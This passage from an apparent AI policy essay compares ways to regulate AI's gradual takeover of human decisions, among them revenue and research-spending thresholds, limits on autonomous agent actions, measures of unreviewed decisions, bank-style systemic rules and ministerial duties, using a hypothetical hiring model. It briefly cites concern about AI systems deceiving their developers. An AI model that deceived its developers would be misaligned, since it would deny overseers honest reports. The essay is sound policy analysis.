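However, the DSA would not cover Model B's role in hiring. In the example of the thousand employers, with 100 applicants for each job, Model B assesses 5 million applications a year. Its users are a few thousand recruiters, and the applicants don't count as users because they never use it. The law would apply to Model B only if its developer also built it into a platform or search engine with 45 million users.

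### Revenue and research spending

California's SB 53 imposes its strictest duties only on developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The revenue test can therefore only reduce the number of developers covered, and could not bring in Model B's developer, whatever that company earned.

A revenue test could also be used alone and would be easy to apply from company accounts, but it could miss a company that makes many decisions at a low price. At the 0.2 cents per application assumed earlier for a small model, screening 5 billion applications would bring in $10 million, a fiftieth of the revenue in California's test. That would cover half of all hiring in an economy with 100 million hires a year. As the price of AI decisions falls, a company can make more of them without reaching the threshold.

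California's legislators anticipated part of this problem. They wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). A state department must also recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. But the law directs the department to aim for definitions that developers can apply before they train or release a model, when nobody can yet count its users.

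Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose applying frontier AI laws to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models, and that courts already have ways to deal with a company that splits itself up to avoid a rule. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report regularly on everything it was training or selling.

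This helps with the problem of lost influence, because Anthropic's five versions of Opus would all belong to one regulated company, and a regular report could cover how customers used them. But research spending is a poor trigger for that reporting duty. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on capability research and then cuts that work from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example. If spending falls in proportion and nothing else counts as research, the company's research spending drops to about $600 million and the law no longer covers it, while its customers receive 2.7 times as much compute.

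Ball and Ramakrishnan worry mainly about dangers at the frontier, such as AI systems that deceive their developers. They concede that models well behind the frontier might also become dangerous, and say they have no very good answer to that. Caputo's worry about laws that rely on watching a few leading companies also applies to a spending test, which fails when many smaller companies can build capable models.

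### Counting what agents do alone

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching the web or sending messages. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes a limit on how many actions in a row an agent may take before a person has to intervene. Before deployment, the developer or the organisation using the agent would give a regulator three things:

- a description of the actions the agent may take
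- the maximum number it may take without a person, and how to count them
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, not the tokens an agent writes while it reasons. The limit would rise gradually. If experience showed that sequences of up to 99 actions carried very little risk, the regulator could allow 100. The agent would keep its own count and stop at the limit.

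Efficiency gains affect a count of actions less than they affect a measure of running compute. A new version of Model B might need a tenth of the compute to reject an applicant, but it would still send one rejection. The count is easier to manipulate, though, because developers propose their own definitions of an action. One developer might count reading a CV, scoring it and replying as three actions, while another might treat them as a single action called "process application".

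A bigger problem is that a short sequence can still matter a great deal. Suppose Model B takes four actions for each application, which adds up to 20 million actions a year for the thousand employers, but never more than four in a row. A limit of 1,000 actions in a row would stop an agent that needed 5,000 steps to plan a single chemistry experiment, but it would never affect Model B.

Osogami aims to prevent human extinction, and limiting long sequences makes more sense if the danger is an agent with elaborate plans. Osogami would count the joint actions of agents that work together, but has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. The actions of separate hiring systems at a thousand employers combine in much the same way.

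Regulators could also treat autonomy as one factor among several. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating the models behind AI agents. Watson, in *Beyond Compute*, proposes a score with thirteen factors, giving 11 per cent of the weight to autonomy, 9 per cent to running compute and 7 per cent to training compute. If each factor were marked from 0 to 10, a system that went from 0 to 10 for running compute would gain only 0.9 points in its total out of 10. The score describes how capable and controllable an AI system is, but no factor measures how many decisions people have stopped making.

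### Measuring what people still decide

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence itself, with separate indicators for the economy, culture and the state. Labour's share of national income has the best data, since statistical offices have published it for decades.

But the share can fall without anyone losing a job or any pay, as in the earlier tax example where AI doubled output. It can also fall because rents or monopoly profits rise, or stay high because a few AI engineers earn very large salaries. Like employment figures, it doesn't measure who makes decisions.

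The share of decisions that AI makes without human review would be a more direct measure, but no country seems to collect it. Some data could come from the records that the AI Act's high-risk rules will require from December 2027. Statisticians would first have to define what counts as a decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, whose definition was so broad that advertising a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. AI already plays a part in a great many hiring decisions under that definition, but it may play a part in very few if only the final job offer counts.

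Human review can also have little influence on decisions. If recruiters look at every recommendation from Model B but overrule only 1 per cent, the share of unreviewed decisions is still zero. An auditor could test the quality of review by giving recruiters a random sample of applications without the recommendations. If they disagreed with Model B on 20 per cent of the sample, they would normally be deferring to it in about 19 of every 20 cases where their own judgement differed. The auditor would have to allow for ordinary inconsistency, since two recruiters often disagree with each other. Such audits are expensive, but a sample of employers would be enough, as it is for employment surveys.

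Kulveit and colleagues' other indicators have patchier data.

| Indicator | Data that exist | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income | National accounts separate labour from capital but not AI from other capital | A bank earns its profit from software, staff and buildings together, so any split is partly arbitrary |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Banks and card companies have payment records | A person may have approved the whole budget in advance |
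| Share of popular content made by AI | Platforms know what people watch and read | Many works are mixed, and platforms cannot reliably tell who wrote a text |
| Complexity of legislation | Governments publish their laws | Laws were complex before AI, and an AI system could draft very readable ones |
| Use of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces | Some agencies publish their contracts | A contract does not show how far officials rely on the product, and security agencies keep many contracts secret |

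Later attempts to measure human influence have been narrow. Sharma and colleagues studied individuals' conversations with one chatbot. Anthropic has disclosed how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee it. These disclosures are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues propose, but they cover only one company.

A law would also need a level at which duties begin. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to find tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence. Until someone answers it, a trigger at, say, a labour share of 50 per cent would be as arbitrary as one at 10^25 FLOP.

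### Acting after deployment

The main objection to these measures, except for research spending and Osogami's limit, is that they come too late, because a model gains users and affects society only after its release.

The delay matters more if people can no longer reverse the change when the law takes effect. In the example of the thousand employers, Model B's share of hires grows by 5 percentage points a year. Suppose officials set the alarm level at 10 per cent, which Model B reaches in year 2. If the statistics take two years to appear and a new law takes another three, the law takes effect in year 7, when Model B's share is 35 per cent.

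If employers lose their last experienced recruiters five years after adopting Model B, only those that adopted it by year 2 have none left. These employers account for 10 per cent of hires, and the others could still go back to human judgement. If the recruiters leave after three years instead, employers without them account for 20 per cent of hires. If Model B's share also doubled every year after the alarm, they would account for 40 per cent. A slow harm therefore leaves time to react only if skills last about as long as the combined delay in statistics and legislation.

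Governments could shorten the delay. A 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records up to June of that year, so some employment figures can be available within months. Figures on the hiring of young people are especially useful as an early sign of a later shortage of experienced staff. Governments could also make skills last longer by requiring important institutions to keep some people in practice before any alarm is raised.

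Measures that change only late in the process are the least suitable for preventing a complete loss of human influence. By the time the loss appeared in the data, people might no longer be able to pass or enforce a law in response.

### The comparison with banks

Financial regulators have faced a similar choice between monitoring large firms and monitoring the whole system. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk to finance, where a widely cited definition refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States and other countries imposed stricter rules on the largest banks. Size thresholds make sense if the danger is the collapse of a very large firm, but they can miss smaller firms that take the same risk.

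American money market funds, which collect savings and lend them out for short periods, were an example from the crisis itself. In September 2008 one fund, with about $60 billion, lost money when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Investors rushed to withdraw from other funds too, until the government guaranteed the funds. In 2010 regulators required funds of every size to hold a minimum amount of assets they could sell quickly.

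In 2023, a size test again missed a dangerous bank failure. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, below the $250 billion at which stricter federal standards applied automatically. When the bank failed, regulators considered the threat to other banks serious enough to guarantee all its deposits.

Some rules already depend on total activity across an industry. When lending across a country grows unusually fast, its regulator can require every bank, even those that have done nothing wrong, to hold extra capital, typically up to 2.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

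The same three kinds of rule could apply to hiring. Suppose AI makes half of an economy's hiring decisions.

| Rule | One model makes all of them | A hundred models make 0.5 per cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Size: covers any model with over 10 per cent of hires | Covers the model | Covers none |
| Activity: covers every employer that screens applicants with AI | Covers all these employers | Covers all these employers |
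| System: above a total of 30 per cent, every employer fills one vacancy in ten without AI | Takes effect | Takes effect |

The hundred models may also be less varied than they look. Hacker and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data can fail at the same time, much as banks do when they hold the same bad loans. Hiring models could similarly share preferences.

The comparison fails in some important ways. Banks' assets and debts are measured in a common unit and checked by auditors, but influence has no unit. A financial crisis is easy to recognise as a breakdown, whereas people could lose influence while their institutions worked better than ever. A central bank can lend to a struggling bank over a weekend, but no authority can replace a generation of recruiters that quickly. If regulators came to rely on AI too, they might lose the independent judgement they need to notice the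 problem.

### Who would bear the duty

Even if the total could be measured well, the law would have to require someone to act on the measurement. One option is to divide responsibility among providers. A woman in California blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not show which company had made the pills. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue several manufacturers, each of which could owe damages in proportion to its share of the market.

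A law could divide responsibility for lost influence in the same way, but the DES case involved an alleged injury to a particular person, and an accurate hiring model may not injure anyone in particular. One provider's withdrawal would hardly change the total, as in the example of the thousand employers. It would also be hard to work out the market share of a model that employers had downloaded and run privately.

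Another option is to hold an industry collectively responsible. Lawfare describes a proposed self-regulatory organisation for AI, modelled on those in American finance, whose rules would have the force of law. In principle, such a body could respond to a total that no single member controlled. But its rules would bind frontier developers, so Model B's supplier might not be a member.

Employers and public bodies are better placed to bear a duty, because they choose which decisions to hand over. A rule for them would apply whichever model they used, including one run on their own computers. If every employer had to fill one vacancy in ten without AI, complying would not put any of them at a disadvantage to domestic competitors. Foreign competitors would still be a problem, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around any rule that costs them much, so they regard limits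 on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

No employer controls the total, however, so a government would have to be responsible for it. Climate law offers a precedent, since a country's emissions also come from millions of sources. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 makes a minister legally responsible for keeping national emissions within a budget. An independent committee reports on progress, and the High Court has twice ruled that the government's plans were unlawful.

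A similar law could make a minister responsible for the share of hiring, lending and benefits decisions that people still make. The minister would then decide what to require of providers and employers. The law would be harder to enforce than a carbon budget, because emissions are much easier to count than decisions. The government would also have a conflict of interest, since its ministries could save money by handing more decisions to AI.
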